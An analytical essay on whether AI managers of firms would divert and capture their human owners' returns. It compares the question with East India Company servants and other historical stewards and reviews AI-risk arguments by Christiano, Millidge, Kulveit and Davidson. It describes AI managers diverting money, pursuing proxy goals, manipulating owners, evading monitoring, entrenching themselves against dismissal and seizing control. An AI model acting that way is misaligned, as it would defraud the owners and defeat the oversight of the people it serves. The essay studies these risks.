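# Whether AI-managed firms would capture their human owners' returns as historical stewards did

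## Absentee owners, stewards and AI-managed firms

Suppose a woman has inherited a freight company and lives on its dividends. AI systems make all the company's decisions, including what prices to quote, which hauliers to hire, what fuel and software to buy, and how much cash to hold back. Last year the company took in $10 million, spent $9 million and paid her the remaining $1 million. She has the accounts and they add up, but she has never run a freight company and cannot judge whether the work needed $9 million or only $8.8 million. If $200,000 of the spending served some end other than hers, she would have no way of knowing.

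An absentee owner is entitled to the income from property that others run, but does not see or take part in the running. Stewards, in the broad sense used here, are the people who run it, including bailiffs, factors (merchants' agents abroad), company servants and managers. They included the attorneys who ran Caribbean sugar estates for planters living in Britain, the Irish middlemen who leased land from absent landlords and sublet it at higher rents, and the branch managers of the Medici bank. The owners' income came through these stewards, who all acquired a reputation for leaving the owner too little of it. AI systems that run firms for human owners might come to hold the same position.

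An AI-managed firm is owned by humans, but AI systems make its operating and spending decisions. Researchers have given AI systems small businesses to run, but some jurisdictions, including Delaware, require company directors to be natural persons. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib 2026) proposes a legal form without that requirement, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp. Its human owner would give a secure digital certificate to an AI manager, which could then make contracts, apply for loans and dispose of assets in the firm's name.

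### What an owner cannot see

Economists treat the owner as a principal and the steward as an agent. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, define an agency relationship as a contract under which one party engages another to perform a service and delegates some decision-making authority. They open with Adam Smith's complaint that company directors, who manage other people's money, watch over it less anxiously than partners watch their own. Jensen and Meckling argue that if both parties pursue their own interests, there is good reason to expect the agent to depart from the principal's interest some of the time. The owner can reduce this divergence by monitoring the agent or designing the agent's pay, and the agent can offer guarantees, but these measures cost money. Agency costs are the sum of what the owner spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on guarantees, and the loss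 that remains.

Some loss therefore remains even when everyone acts sensibly. Suppose auditors would charge the freight company's owner $50,000 a year and cut the misspent $200,000 to $80,000. She should hire them, because her agency costs would fall to $130,000. But she should not pay another $100,000 to prevent the remaining $80,000 from being misspent.

The gap arises from two kinds of ignorance. One is hidden information, which is what the steward knows about the property or his own abilities that the owner does not. The other is hidden action, which is what the steward does unobserved. A poor dividend might come from expensive fuel or from a careless manager, and an owner who can observe neither the market nor the manager cannot tell which. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) finds both problems in AI agents. A user can seldom be sure in advance that a general-purpose system can do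 a specialised job, and may be no surer afterwards that it did the job well.

How much income a steward can hide from an owner depends on the property. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), an essay on what the fate of the landed aristocracy implies for human investors, points out that farmland yields were stable and widely known, so landlords could take nearly the whole surplus as rent. But industrialists knew what a mill would earn on a given site and landlords did not, so industrialists kept the surplus that landlords didn't know to charge for.

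Agency rent is what an agent gains from the owner's ignorance, beyond the pay needed to hire it. Agency cost is broader because it also includes money the steward wastes, which the owner loses without anyone gaining. Rent lasts where the owner can neither see the steward's work perfectly nor replace the steward easily. Hidden action alone is not enough. If twenty equally able stewards compete for a post, they will bid down their wages by roughly what they expect to skim, which makes up the owner's loss. An AI system draws no salary, so the price of hiring it is the licence and the computing power it runs on. Its rent would be any further resources it diverted to its own objective or to that of the people who made it.

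The owner's exposure also depends on the kind of claim she holds. A residual claim, such as an ordinary share, is a right to whatever is left after everyone else has been paid. A fixed claim, such as rent or debt, is a right to a set sum whatever the firm earns. In *Stockholder, Manager, and Creditor Interests*, Jensen and Smith treat the interests of the two groups of claimholders as conflicting, a conflict that contracts such as bonds and leases are meant to limit. Suppose the freight company would have had $1.2 million to distribute without any diversion. As a shareholder, the owner bears the loss of every diverted dollar. If she instead held a bond paying $700,000 a year, the managers could divert $500,000 before she lost anything, but she would gain nothing extra from a good year.

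### Four ways to lose

An owner can lose through bad management, diversion, capture or open seizure. Bad management is incompetence or neglect. Diversion is using the owner's money or assets for a purpose the owner did not authorise. Capture is diversion that lasts and accumulates, so that income or control passes from the owner to the manager or to someone behind the manager. Open seizure is taking the property itself, by force or by changing the law.

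Old complaints about stewards often fail to distinguish theft from extravagance. Machiavelli wrote that Lorenzo de' Medici lost most of his private fortune because his agents managed his affairs as if they belonged to a prince and not to a private man. This could describe either theft or extravagance. Adam Smith also blamed the branch managers, according to *Francesco Sassetti and the Downfall of the Medici Banking House* (1943), but he used the case to show that rulers make poor merchants, which suggests he had waste in mind.

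The Caribbean evidence is better. Smith and Forster's *'The Curse of the Caribbean'?* (2018) found no evidence that sugar estates did worse or better under agents than under owners. It compared output and revenue on 108 estates in St Vincent and the Grenadines from 1814 to 1829, allowing for lasting differences between estates such as soil and elevation. Historians had long held that absentee ownership ruined the sugar estates, and Eric Williams called it "the curse of the Caribbean" in 1944. Barry Higman's *Plantation Jamaica, 1750-1850* (2005) defended the attorneys who managed estates for absentee owners, arguing that they had reputations to protect and that they forced more output from the enslaved people whose labour produced all the income.

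This seriously weakens the charge of bad management but barely affects the charge of diversion, because Smith and Forster had no data on costs and so could not measure profit. An attorney could have brought in a full crop and padded the bills for timber and mules without the padding showing up in their figures.

With AI-managed firms, too, diversion and capture are the losses that need explaining. Bad management tends to show in the results eventually, and a better manager can fix it. Open seizure is a matter for armies, courts and legislatures, and the owner knows that it has happened. Diversion and capture can be hard to notice because the owner keeps her shares and still receives a dividend, and a more capable manager can hide more.

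The line between diversion and open seizure is not sharp, however. One test is whether the owner, on finding out, can dismiss the manager and recover the money. If she can, she has suffered diversion. If dismissal would destroy the firm because the manager controls the accounts, contracts and computing it depends on, her title may no longer be worth much. A manager or its maker might also spend money diverted through padded bills on changing the law, which would turn diversion into seizure. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* puts the practical point of no return well before humans cease to be owners on paper.

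The A-corp proposal shows how easily AI managers could capture owners' returns without any wrongdoing. Arbel and colleagues expect the firms that survive competition to be those whose goals match those of their senior AI managers. They also see it as an advantage that these managers could lawfully accumulate assets and spend them on their own goals. Unless the owner shares those goals, this would be close to capture.

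### Three conditions and their counterparts

Historical owners were vulnerable to their stewards because they knew less than the stewards did, were far away, and could not have judged the work even if they had watched it.

A bailiff knew the soil, the tenants and the price of cattle. An AI manager would have far more such knowledge, since every invoice and message in the firm could pass through it. But a landlord could guess that his bailiff wanted money, ease or a good match for a daughter, whereas an AI manager's aims would be harder to guess. Hadfield and Koh (2025) write of AI agents in *An Economy of AI Agents* that "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing", because designers cannot write down everything they want from a system, just as the parties to a contract cannot foresee every dispute.

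Distance mattered because it caused delay. By the time a planter in England had read a letter from Jamaica and answered it, the crop might have sailed. The owner of the freight company can open its records at any hour, so distance no longer causes delay. The problem is now the number of decisions the AI makes between one look at the records and the next. Kolt doubts that ordinary monitoring will work on agents that make uninterpretable decisions at unprecedented speed and scale, and quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 of machines that finish acting before anyone has the data to intervene.

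Disclosure gives owners information, but not the competence to judge it. A landlord who could see every lease might still not have recognised that the terms were foolish. The owner of an AI-managed firm seems worse off, because the landlord could at least learn farming or pay a neighbour who knew it. If AI systems come to run firms better than people can, no human adviser will be able to judge their work reliably, and the owner will have to ask another AI system. The two cases are therefore most alike in the owners' lack of competence and least alike in their distance from what they own.

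### The argument by analogy

Set out in steps, the argument from the historical stewards runs as follows.

1. Stewards of absentee owners often took a large part of the owners' income, over and above their pay.
2. They could do so because they knew more than the owners, who were far away and could not judge the work.
3. Human owners of AI-managed firms will face counterparts of these conditions that are about as severe.
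4. An AI manager, or someone behind it, will have a use for the firm's money that the owner did not authorise.
5. Diverted money will build up about as fast as it did in the stewards' hands.
6. So the owners of AI-managed firms will lose their returns on something like the historical scale.

The historical evidence for premise 1 is mixed, as the sugar estates show. The East India Company is a stronger case, because its servants made fortunes while its shareholders did not. The disputes over AI mostly concern premises 3 to 5, where critics have proposed three ways in which the analogy fails.

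One objection is that premise 4 may be false because an AI system has no personal consumption. Kolt records an older view among legal scholars that computers "do not embezzle", but notes that it predates present systems by decades. Hadfield and Koh add that AI agents need not dislike work, and that designers might in principle rule out shirking altogether. The usual reply is that a system that wants nothing for itself can still divert returns if it pursues a proxy, a measure that replaces what its owner wants. An AI freight manager trained to maximise tonnage might spend $200,000 on lorries that increase tonnage but not profit.

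Another proposed difference from the historical case is cheap monitoring by other AI systems, which would undercut premise 3. The owner of an AI-managed firm could perhaps afford constant supervision by an honest expert, which no planter could afford for his attorney. Hadfield and Koh think that AI agents may be better than people at disciplining other AI agents. They also mention that such agents may have ways to cheat that humans cannot detect, so it matters whether the monitor serves the owner or the managing AI.

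The last break, faster compounding, hurts the owner, unlike the others. If capital grows much faster in an AI economy than it did in the eighteenth century, premise 5 understates the danger, and a leak that a landlord could have ignored for a lifetime might shift control within years. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* sets out the contrary assumption that everyone will have roughly equally good AI investment advisers, so everyone's capital will grow at the same rate and the distribution of wealth will stay about the same. That follows only if owners receive the growth on their capital.

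### What would count as a yes

Owners are close to certain to lose something to AI managers, since Jensen and Meckling's reasoning applies to almost any delegation. Answering yes to this report's question therefore has to mean more than that some loss occurs. A perfectly loyal manager is also the wrong standard of comparison, because nobody can hire one. Suppose an AI manager doubled the freight company's distributable profit from $1.2 million to $2.4 million and diverted a quarter of it. The owner would receive $1.8 million, more than the $1.2 million a perfectly honest human manager could have paid her, so she would be right to keep the AI manager, at least for that year.

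AI-managed firms would capture their owners' returns as historical stewards did if, year after year, a substantial part of the firms' earnings went to ends the owners did not choose, and the resulting wealth made the manager, or the people behind it, harder to remove. This could happen while owners grow richer. For example, an owner's dividend could double in ten years while the sums beyond the owner's reach grew twentyfold. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) calls one such outcome "relative disempowerment", in which people keep considerable wealth and purchasing power but steadily lose influence over the economy.

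But a falling share of the world's wealth does not prove capture either. Many aristocrats declined because the new fortunes were in railways and steel, which they did not own, so their share could fall without anyone taking their money. Capture requires that someone diverted money from the owners' property.

AI-managed firms would not be capturing their owners' returns if owners lost no more than they lose to competent human managers today and could still dismiss the manager and access the assets. A firm that pays out less each year and reinvests the rest in assets the owner formally holds is harder to judge. The reinvestment is prudent if the owner could have the money on request, and otherwise it is capture.

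## How East India Company servants grew rich at the shareholders' expense

A royal charter gave the English East India Company a monopoly of English trade with Asia in 1600. By the eighteenth century its shareholders elected twenty-four directors in London, who employed "servants" in Calcutta, Madras and Bombay to buy cotton cloth, silk and other goods for sale at home. This arrangement paid the shareholders a steady income for half a century. Then, between 1757 and 1772, servants in Bengal made fortunes on an unprecedented scale, and the Company ran out of cash. The directors had always been far from India and known little about it, so something else must explain why their servants cost the Company so much more after 1757.

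### Small salaries and private trade

Between 1700 and 1757 the directors sent 303 servants to Bengal. Casas-Arce and Hejeebu (2004), in *Job Design and the Benefits of Private Trade*, reconstructed their terms from the Company's archive. A servant received board, lodging and a small salary that rose strictly with seniority. It took him eleven years to reach £40 a year, about what a middle-class family in England needed, and he would probably die before then. Of those who joined between 1700 and 1724, 31% died within five years.

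Private trade drew men to India. The Company let its employees trade within Asia on their own account and in the Company's time. According to Mentz (2018), in *Merchants and States*, the Company had given up its own trade between Asian ports in 1665 and left it to them. From Madras they sent ships to Persia, Manila and China. Elihu Yale, a governor of Madras, made over £100,000, but he warned a young merchant that it had taken nearly thirty years of patience.

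Company servants who traded for themselves relied heavily on their employer's resources. They stored goods in the Company's forts and often shipped them on its vessels under armed escort. In 1717 the Mughal court exempted the Company from customs and inland taxes in Bengal for 3,000 rupees a year, and the servants insisted that the exemption covered their own goods too.

The directors could not have supervised any of this closely. A letter they wrote on 11 November 1768 reached Calcutta on 31 May 1769, so a question and its answer took over a year. They therefore gave the servants considerable latitude. In 1732 they told the Bengal council that if some accident made their orders unworkable, they would not object to the council departing from those orders to protect the Company's profits.

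The owners did fairly well. The House of Commons' Committee of Secrecy examined the Company's books and added up the dividends from Christmas 1708 to midsummer 1756. They came to about £12.5 million, or 8.2% a year on the Company's nominal capital of roughly £3.2 million.

### The loyalty condition

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom argued in 1991 that an employer should let an agent run a private business only if the agent also has a financial stake in the employer's results, because otherwise the agent's attention will drift to the private business. The Company paid flat wages and encouraged private trade anyway. Yet *Contract Enforcement in the English East India Company* (Hejeebu 2005) concludes that private trade and dismissal made the contracts work, while salaries and the bonds that servants gave before employment did little.

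The two worked together because a servant who lost his post also lost his private business. The Company usually gave a dismissed man a year to settle his accounts and then shipped him home, away from his partners, the tax exemption and the free warehouse. To keep his post, he had to send back the goods on the directors' order lists in the right quantity and quality, which the directors could check in London without knowing anything about Calcutta.

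Private trade also became more valuable the longer a servant stayed. Hejeebu traced 1,493 remittances that servants in Bengal sent home between 1747 and 1756 (reported in Casas-Arce and Hejeebu). Servants sent an average of £139 a year in their first five years of service, £406 in the next five, £1,416 in years 11 to 15 and £2,297 in years 16 to 20. The senior men, who controlled most of the Company's property, therefore had the most to lose.

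The argument comes down to a condition. Let *T* be what a servant could take at once by betraying the Company. Let *V* be the expected value of keeping his post, which is the income of each remaining year, less what he could earn elsewhere, weighted by his chance of being alive to receive it. Let *q* be the chance that betrayal would cost him the post. He stays loyal while

*T* < *q* × *V*.

If dismissal is certain, *q* is 1, and the servant stays loyal as long as his post is worth more than what he could take at once.

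A servant who has survived ten years might hope to serve ten more. If he has no prospects in England and a 7% risk of death each year, roughly what the figure of 31% over five years implies, his remaining career is worth about £12,000 at the average remittances. A 50% chance of being caught would be enough to deter him from stealing £5,000. With two years left, his post is worth only about £4,000, so he would steal the £5,000 even if he were certain to be dismissed. These estimates are rough because remittances exclude profits that stayed in India or went home by other routes.

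Delay weakened the threat of dismissal. An accusation took about seven months to reach London, and a dismissal took another seven to come back. The servant then had a year to settle his affairs, so he could go on trading for about two years after the offence.

The evidence for Hejeebu's account is good but not conclusive. The Company dismissed, suspended or transferred 40 of the 303 servants, and the senior men ran a 23% risk of dismissal. These figures show that the threat was real, but they may also mean that senior men cheated more. Casas-Arce and Hejeebu illustrate the rising value of the post with Richard Becher, who sent home nothing in his first eight years and £6,648 in his last year, 1758. The Company had just conquered Bengal, so the conquest may explain the increase as much as his seniority does.

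The directors were not impartial enforcers either. They gave posts to friends and business associates, and some had made their own money in private trade. Mentz quotes one director, Edward Harrison, who wrote in 1726 to a man trading in breach of his covenants: "as a director in strictness I ought not to know". The directors mostly enforced the rules that mattered to the Company's cargoes and overlooked other breaches.

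### What conquest put within reach

Before 1757 a local ruler could also punish the servants. In evidence printed in the House of Commons' *Report from the Select Committee* (1773), Becher said that when the English displeased Alivardi Khan, the nawab (ruler) of Bengal until 1756, the nawab stopped their trade and posted troops around their trading stations until they came to terms. Alivardi once took about 350,000 rupees from them.

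In June 1757 a Company force under Robert Clive defeated Alivardi's successor, Siraj-ud-Daula, at Plassey. Clive put Mir Jafar, a noble who had betrayed the nawab, on the throne. Mir Jafar rewarded the men responsible, giving Clive £234,000, nearly twenty times the value of the ten-year career in the example above. The servants installed new nawabs in 1760, 1763 and 1765, and collected presents each time. The select committee traced about £2.2 million of presents between 1757 and 1766. By comparison, ten years of dividends at 6%, the rate the Company was then paying, came to about £1.9 million.

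Mir Jafar also gave Clive a *jagir*, an income from land. The Company owed the nawab rent for territory around Calcutta, and from 1759 it owed that rent to Clive, its own servant. It was worth between £26,000 and £29,000 a year, depending on the exchange rate. Directors hostile to Clive stopped the payments in 1763. He sued and rallied shareholders' votes, some of them from stock he had bought and divided among friends. In 1764 the shareholders confirmed the grant for ten years and sent him back to Bengal as governor. Clive was by then using his fortune to influence how the owners treated him, which is capture in the sense used here.

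Servants also extended their duty-free trade into the interior of Bengal, where their agents carried salt, tobacco and betel nut under Company passes while local competitors paid full duty. The nawab Mir Kasim protested, and in 1763 he abolished the duties for everyone, which wiped out the servants' advantage. The quarrel led to war, and the Company paid to defend a privilege whose profits went to its servants.

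In August 1765 the Mughal emperor, Shah Alam II, granted the Company the revenues of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa in return for a yearly tribute, which the Company later stopped paying. Tharoor, in *An Era of Darkness*, a polemic against British rule, describes the emperor as browbeaten into it. The grant gave servants another way to enrich themselves. Under revenue farming, a leaseholder paid a fixed sum for the right to collect a district's taxes and kept whatever he collected above it. Some servants held such leases in the names of their Indian agents. A servant who could get the fixed sum set low kept money that would otherwise have gone to the Company.

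These opportunities changed both sides of the loyalty condition. *T* had grown enormously, while dismissal had become a much weaker deterrent, because it meant being sent home, and a man who had made £50,000 in three years wanted to go home anyway. *In the shadow of the company* (Nierstrasz 2008), which compares the English company with its Dutch rival, adds that the new sources of income brought in far more than private trade and required less time and capital.

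The directors tried to forbid presents by requiring servants to sign covenants. The covenants reached Calcutta in January 1765, but the council left them unsigned. When Mir Jafar died a few weeks later, the council's members chose his successor and accepted roughly £140,000 more in presents.

The directors could no longer learn much about their servants' performance from the amount of goods that reached London. Bengal's taxes now paid for the cloth, so the Company could ship far more of it without sending silver from England. It exported £795,000 of bullion in the year to March 1757 and none in the year to March 1768. Its sales rose from about £2.1 million in the year to March 1757 to £3.5 million in the year to March 1769. By the old test, the servants would have seemed to be performing better than ever.

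The Committee of Secrecy tried to separate the profits of trade from the costs of territory but had to give up, because the books from India did not distinguish commercial spending from other spending. Clerks at home had entered the cost of raising soldiers under merchandise and the cost of shipping them under freight.

### How the money came home

A servant with a fortune in rupees still had to turn it into pounds. One way was to pay the rupees into the Company's treasury in Calcutta in exchange for a bill, an order on the directors to pay him sterling in London at a later date. In moderation this suited the Company, which could spend the rupees on cloth and pay the bill from the proceeds. But the bill fell due whether or not the cloth had sold, so the directors capped the total value of bills each year.

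In October 1769 the Bengal council opened its treasury to anyone who wanted to send money home. It could issue about £213,000 of bills for the 1770 season under its standing orders, and about £229,000 under special orders that arrived in January 1770, but it issued £1,063,067. The Committee of Secrecy concluded that the Company's shortage of cash in England was "principally owing" to the bills drawn in India that season.

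The council also gave its own side, the Company's servants, a slightly better exchange rate than outsiders. The standing orders allowed £70,000 of bills at 2 shillings per rupee, plus a further amount at 2s 3d that rose with the Company's purchases of cloth and silk. The special orders set 2s 2½d with no interest, but the council offered 2s 2½d to outsiders and 2s 3d to servants, with interest for both. It issued bills worth about £500,000, nearly half the total, at the servants' rate. For every 100,000 rupees paid in, a servant received £11,250 in London before interest, and an outsider about £11,040.

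The council argued that Bengal needed a reserve for emergencies, and that people sending money home through the French were giving a rival funds to trade or make war. The second argument had some merit, since the French did finance themselves partly in this way. But neither argument justifies a better rate for servants. The council also could not blame slow letters, because it had known of the special orders for more than nine months when it voted, in October 1770, to keep the treasury open until January.

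The Company received rupees for the bills, so the bills were not theft. But they cost it extra exchange and interest and, more seriously, committed it to paying cash on fixed dates. About £373,000 fell due in 1772 and £345,000 in each of the next two years, compared with about £192,000 for a full year's dividend at 6%.

### Rising dividends, growing debts

The shareholders, meanwhile, were also taking money out of the Company. Clive had reported that the revenues would leave it a surplus of about £1.65 million a year, and they wanted it at once. They raised the dividend from 6% to 10% in 1766 and voted for 12½% the next year. Parliament blocked the second increase for a time and demanded £400,000 a year for the Treasury. An agreement in 1769 let the dividend rise in stages to 12½%, at which level it also cost the Company £400,000 a year.

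The surplus did not appear. Armies and fortifications absorbed much of the revenue, and famine struck Bengal in 1769 and 1770. In 1770 the council there decided to buy a further 2.5 million rupees' worth of goods with bonds, which added to the Company's debt in India. In the account of the Company he added to *The Wealth of Nations* in 1784, Adam Smith lists its debts by 1773: arrears to the Treasury, unpaid customs duties, a large loan from the Bank of England, and more than £1.2 million of bills from India that he thought it had "wantonly accepted".

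A banking panic in June 1772 made it hard for the Company to borrow more. It cut its dividend to 6% and asked the government for a loan of £1.4 million. The loan came with the Regulating Act of 1773, which began a takeover that Parliament carried much further in 1784.

The servants' bills were therefore the largest single drain on the Company's cash. But the shareholders also voted themselves dividends the Company did not have the money to pay, and the state took at least as much as the shareholders did. Even with honest servants, the Company might have struggled to pay both through a famine.

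### Who bore the loss

The nawabs of Bengal gave most of the presents out of taxes and treasure, and it is far from obvious that the shareholders would have received the money if the servants had refused it. Tharoor puts the spoils that Clive transferred to the Company after Plassey at £2.5 million, which would mean that the shareholders shared in the plunder. Their clearest losses came from wars over private privileges, tax leases let for too little and bills on bad terms. The books are in too poor a state for anyone to total these losses with much confidence.

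The dividend gives an idea of the shareholders' loss. It was 6% in 1756, before the Company had conquered anything, and 6% again at the end of 1772, when the Company controlled the taxes of one of the richest regions in Asia. Shareholders had received higher dividends for a few years in between, but the lasting gains from the conquest had gone to the servants, the soldiers and the Treasury.

The people of Bengal lost far more than the shareholders did. Warren Hastings, who became governor in 1772, estimated that the famine had killed a third of them. Many historians now think that estimate too high, but the dead numbered in the millions. Hastings also reported that the Company had collected more revenue in 1771 than before the famine. Becher had written from Bengal in 1769 that the country's people were worse off since the Company took over the revenues. Economic historians who study the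 "drain of wealth" therefore count the Company's own profits as part of India's loss, as Nogues-Marco (2021) does in *Measuring Colonial Extraction*.

Historians also disagree about private trade itself. The sociologists Erikson and Bearman mapped 4,572 Company voyages between 1601 and 1833. They argue that captains who broke the rules to trade privately within Asia linked its ports into a single network, which the Company had never planned. Mentz likewise argues that the Company survived where other chartered companies failed because it was willing to shelter private traders. The Company also taxed them, charging 5% on goods they brought into Madras. Nierstrasz sees private trade as a substitute for pay, rather than as a conflict of interest or a triumph of free enterprise. On this account, both the English and the Dutch companies used it where they had little else to offer. Dutch servants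 preferred posts in Ceylon, where they had no private trade, because the expected rewards were higher.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the favourable evidence comes mainly from trade between ports, most of it before the conquest. Such trade could coexist with the Company's business and even help it. But the servants did nothing for the Company's cloth trade by selling a throne, and their untaxed salt dealing provoked a war that the shareholders had to fund.

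Adam Smith blamed the Company's dual role as merchant and ruler, according to Donoghue (2024) in *Adam Smith on the “Wretched Spirit of Monopoly” in the East Indies*. Smith also doubted that the owners minded as much as they should have, because he thought many bought stock less for the dividend than for a say in "the appointment of the plunderers of India". A shareholder with influence could place a son or a nephew in Bengal, so such owners had little reason to dismiss anyone.

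The Company's stewards in Bengal were useful to its shareholders as long as their fortunes depended on keeping their posts, and keeping their posts depended on something the shareholders could check. Conquest ended both conditions within a few years. Better pay would not have restored them, because the £234,000 present Clive received was more than the Company paid all its shareholders in a year. When a steward can take more at once than the property yields its owners, they cannot afford to buy his loyalty. They have to keep the money out of his reach or find someone with the power to take it back.

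## The case that AI managers would capture owners' returns

The East India Company's shareholders lost money to the people who ran their property. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, Beren Millidge draws a warning from different owners, the landed aristocracy. Millidge is answering people who expect humans to live on dividends from an economy that AI systems run. Aristocrats seemed well placed to do much the same when the Industrial Revolution began, because they controlled politics and owned most of the capital, which the new industries needed in large amounts. Within one or two centuries they were minor players at best. Their decline was violent in many countries, but Millidge points out that it was peaceful in many others.

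### Why the aristocrats fell behind

One reason was that capital, which had mostly been farmland, changed. Factories, canals and railways were riskier but paid far more, and their owners could keep building more of them, so industrialists who started with much less soon overtook the landlords. Millidge expects AI to create new kinds of capital too, including AI systems, computing power and assets nobody can yet describe. The owners of today's capital would have to sell some of it and buy things they do not understand.

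In principle, an aristocrat could have mortgaged his estate and bought a little of every new industry, as investors now try to do with index funds. Millidge doubts that anyone can do this well during an upheaval, because most of the growth comes from a few sectors and from new firms, which may hardly need outside investors. Many industrialists borrowed enough to buy one factory and used its profits to buy the next. Suppose a fund holds every firm in an economy, worth $100 billion. Ten years later, the economy's firms are worth $300 billion, but $120 billion of that is in new firms that never sold the fund shares. The fund has grown by 80%, but its share of the total value has fallen from 100% to 60%.

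Owners of the old capital can also charge newcomers for using it. To keep all the gains, they would need a monopoly and would have to charge each borrower the most it could pay. Suppose three AI-run ventures each need $100 million and could pay 10%, 25% and 40% a year for it. A monopoly lender who knew what each could pay would collect $75 million a year. A lender who didn't know would do best to charge everyone 25%. The weakest venture would then drop out, and the lender would collect $50 million and leave $15 million with the strongest. Millidge thinks even a cartel of landlords would have had this problem with industrialists. Landlords also had little bargaining power, since many of them had sites to rent out and few people knew how to run a mill.

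Finally, owners have little control over managers. Managers concentrate on one firm, while an investor may hold shares in hundreds and has little reason to study any of them. Investors can usually prevent only the worst abuses. Millidge expects AI managers to weaken investors' control further, because they would be cleverer and faster than investors, coordinate more easily with one another, and work in the parts of the economy that people find hardest to follow. Any small share of the gains that went to AI systems instead of owners would also compound.

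### Falling behind or losing to a steward

Only some of these arguments concern capture, which requires someone to divert money from the owner's own property. The arguments about new capital and index funds explain how owners could fall behind, as the aristocrats did, but not why an AI manager would take the returns on what its owner holds.

They also depend on who owns the new firms. The aristocrats lost ground to other people. If humans own the new AI-managed firms, some humans will fall behind others, but humans as a group will hold both the old capital and the new. AI systems could take the industrialists' place only if they had wealth of their own. Millidge concedes that businesses have little direct incentive to build such independent AI agents, and expects them to come from mistakes, hostile people or a gradual increase in autonomy. AI systems may also be able to acquire wealth lawfully.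 Arbel and colleagues think that the owner of an A-corp would not naturally let its AI manager spend the firm's assets on the manager's own goals, but might allow this as a kind of salary if the firm did well.

The argument about pricing partly holds. A landlord who let a mill site too cheaply because he didn't know its value had made a bad bargain, but the industrialist owed him no loyalty and had taken nothing from him. A manager does owe the owner loyalty, so a manager who exploits the same ignorance is diverting the owner's returns.

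Millidge's point about control holds fully, because it describes the advantage that stewards have always had. But the aristocrats' decline is poor evidence for it, since Millidge does not blame that decline on their bailiffs. The East India Company is better evidence, although its servants could take so much only after a conquest.

The aristocrats' weak bargaining position may not recur either. Industrialists did well partly because their skills were rare. If anyone with money can buy as much skilled AI labour as they want, skill will no longer be scarce and the advantage will return to people with capital. Contrary to Millidge, *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* predicts that AI that replaces human labour will make existing powers more effective and entrenched, and give society less reason to care about people in general.

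### Goals that are easy to measure

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano makes a stronger argument for capture in *What failure looks like* (2019), in which nobody needs to steal anything at first. Machine learning works best on goals that people can measure quickly, because a system can try an enormous number of strategies and keep the ones that score well. It could learn by trial and error how to persuade a man to vote for a candidate, but not how to help him work out whether that candidate would bring about the society he wants. Christiano lists several such pairs, one of which contrasts a person's "wealth on paper" with their "effective control over resources".

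On this account, investors will own shares in increasingly profitable corporations and will sometimes try to use the profits to change the world, but eventually their advisers will "manipulate them into thinking they've had an impact". Suppose the freight company's owner gives $300,000 of her dividend to improve reading in local schools, and an AI adviser manages the gift. If its training rewarded it for satisfying clients, it might spend the money on whatever produces the most pleasing reports, whether or not any child reads better. The freight company's accounts would show nothing wrong, because she would have lost the use of her money only after the firm had paid her in full.

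People can fix a bad measure once they notice it. The owner, for example, could pay for independent reading tests. Christiano expects such fixes to work until the systems become too complex for people to correct without AI, which would again pursue something measurable. Meanwhile, people really would be getting richer. He accepts that the early stages would look much like corporate lobbying or familiar principal-agent problems. The forecast is therefore hard to test, because for years the evidence for it would look like the usual faults of firms.

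### Managers that seek influence

The second half of Christiano's essay concerns AI systems that seek influence for themselves. Training selects systems that perform well, and a system that sought influence would perform well to get it. Christiano does not know how often training would produce such systems. Influence would help a system achieve many different goals, which makes such systems more likely. But training changes systems gradually, so it might settle on roughly the right behaviour before a system is sophisticated enough to gain anything by seeking influence.

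Early on, these systems would make themselves useful and earn money for their owners as well as themselves. They would not need unusually large agency rents, because a manager that sought influence would always use even a modest rent to make itself harder to remove, as Clive did. Many of the Company's servants wanted to take their fortunes home and live on them, but Clive also used his to buy shareholders' votes. Robin Hanson objects in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that research on agency has not found cleverer agents to be more troublesome, other things equal.

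As in Bengal, such a manager's loyalty would depend partly on how likely it was to lose its post if it betrayed the owners. Owners could keep that likelihood high as long as they could dismiss one system and carry on with others. Christiano's worst case begins once so much of the economy and government depends on AI that people could not recover if many systems failed together. Owners could then no longer credibly threaten to dismiss all the systems at once, and the systems could stop cooperating; an automated corporation, for example, might "just take the money and run".

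In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano imagined people delegating their work to 100 billion AI "employees". Christiano argued that people could not reverse that decision later, because AI systems would be doing almost everything in the world and would not want them to. The Company never depended on its servants to that degree, because it could always send out more young men from England.

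### Owners who keep their rights

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, explains why owners might hand over control without any AI system seeking it. If the freight company's owner insists on approving every large contract, she will lose customers to a rival whose AI manager agrees terms in seconds. Investors will prefer the rival too, so each owner has good reason to delegate.

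Most people now influence the economy by working and spending. Wages have made up about 60% of American national income for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of it. If wages fall towards zero, people's influence will depend on their capital and on government payments, while AI systems make more of the decisions about investment, suppliers and hiring. Kulveit and colleagues think that nearly all economic activity could end up serving AI operations, such as building computing infrastructure, even if people still lived well. In a worse case, AI systems would outbid people for land and energy. The economy could gradually shift this way even if every AI system did the job its owner gave it. To detect the shift, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much they spend unsupervised.

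But owners can delegate decisions and still keep the proceeds. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), the researcher Tom Davidson points out that an owner could stay competitive by letting AI systems make money for her without oversight. Competition doesn't require the AI systems to keep any of that money. If they earn no wages, all income goes to the human owners of capital. AI systems can also find the new investments that Millidge's aristocrats missed. Davidson concludes that the most convincing versions of the argument either require AI systems that don't do what their owners want or end with a few humans holding the power.

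This is a serious objection to *Gradual Disempowerment*, but it does not affect Christiano's argument, because Christiano assumes that the systems pursue something other than what their owners want. Davidson also tries to build the best case for the other side, in which about 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs sell systems that do not seek power but do not quite serve their users either. Owners come to think it harmless for an AI system to spend some resources on its own preferences, and they choose assistants that play down the risks. Careful investors object, but they use AI less and become a shrinking minority. Davidson doubts that AI would stay slightly unfaithful for long, since millions of AI systems would be working on the problem. Davidson thinks that all humans losing power even though AI does what its developers intend is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration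 of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

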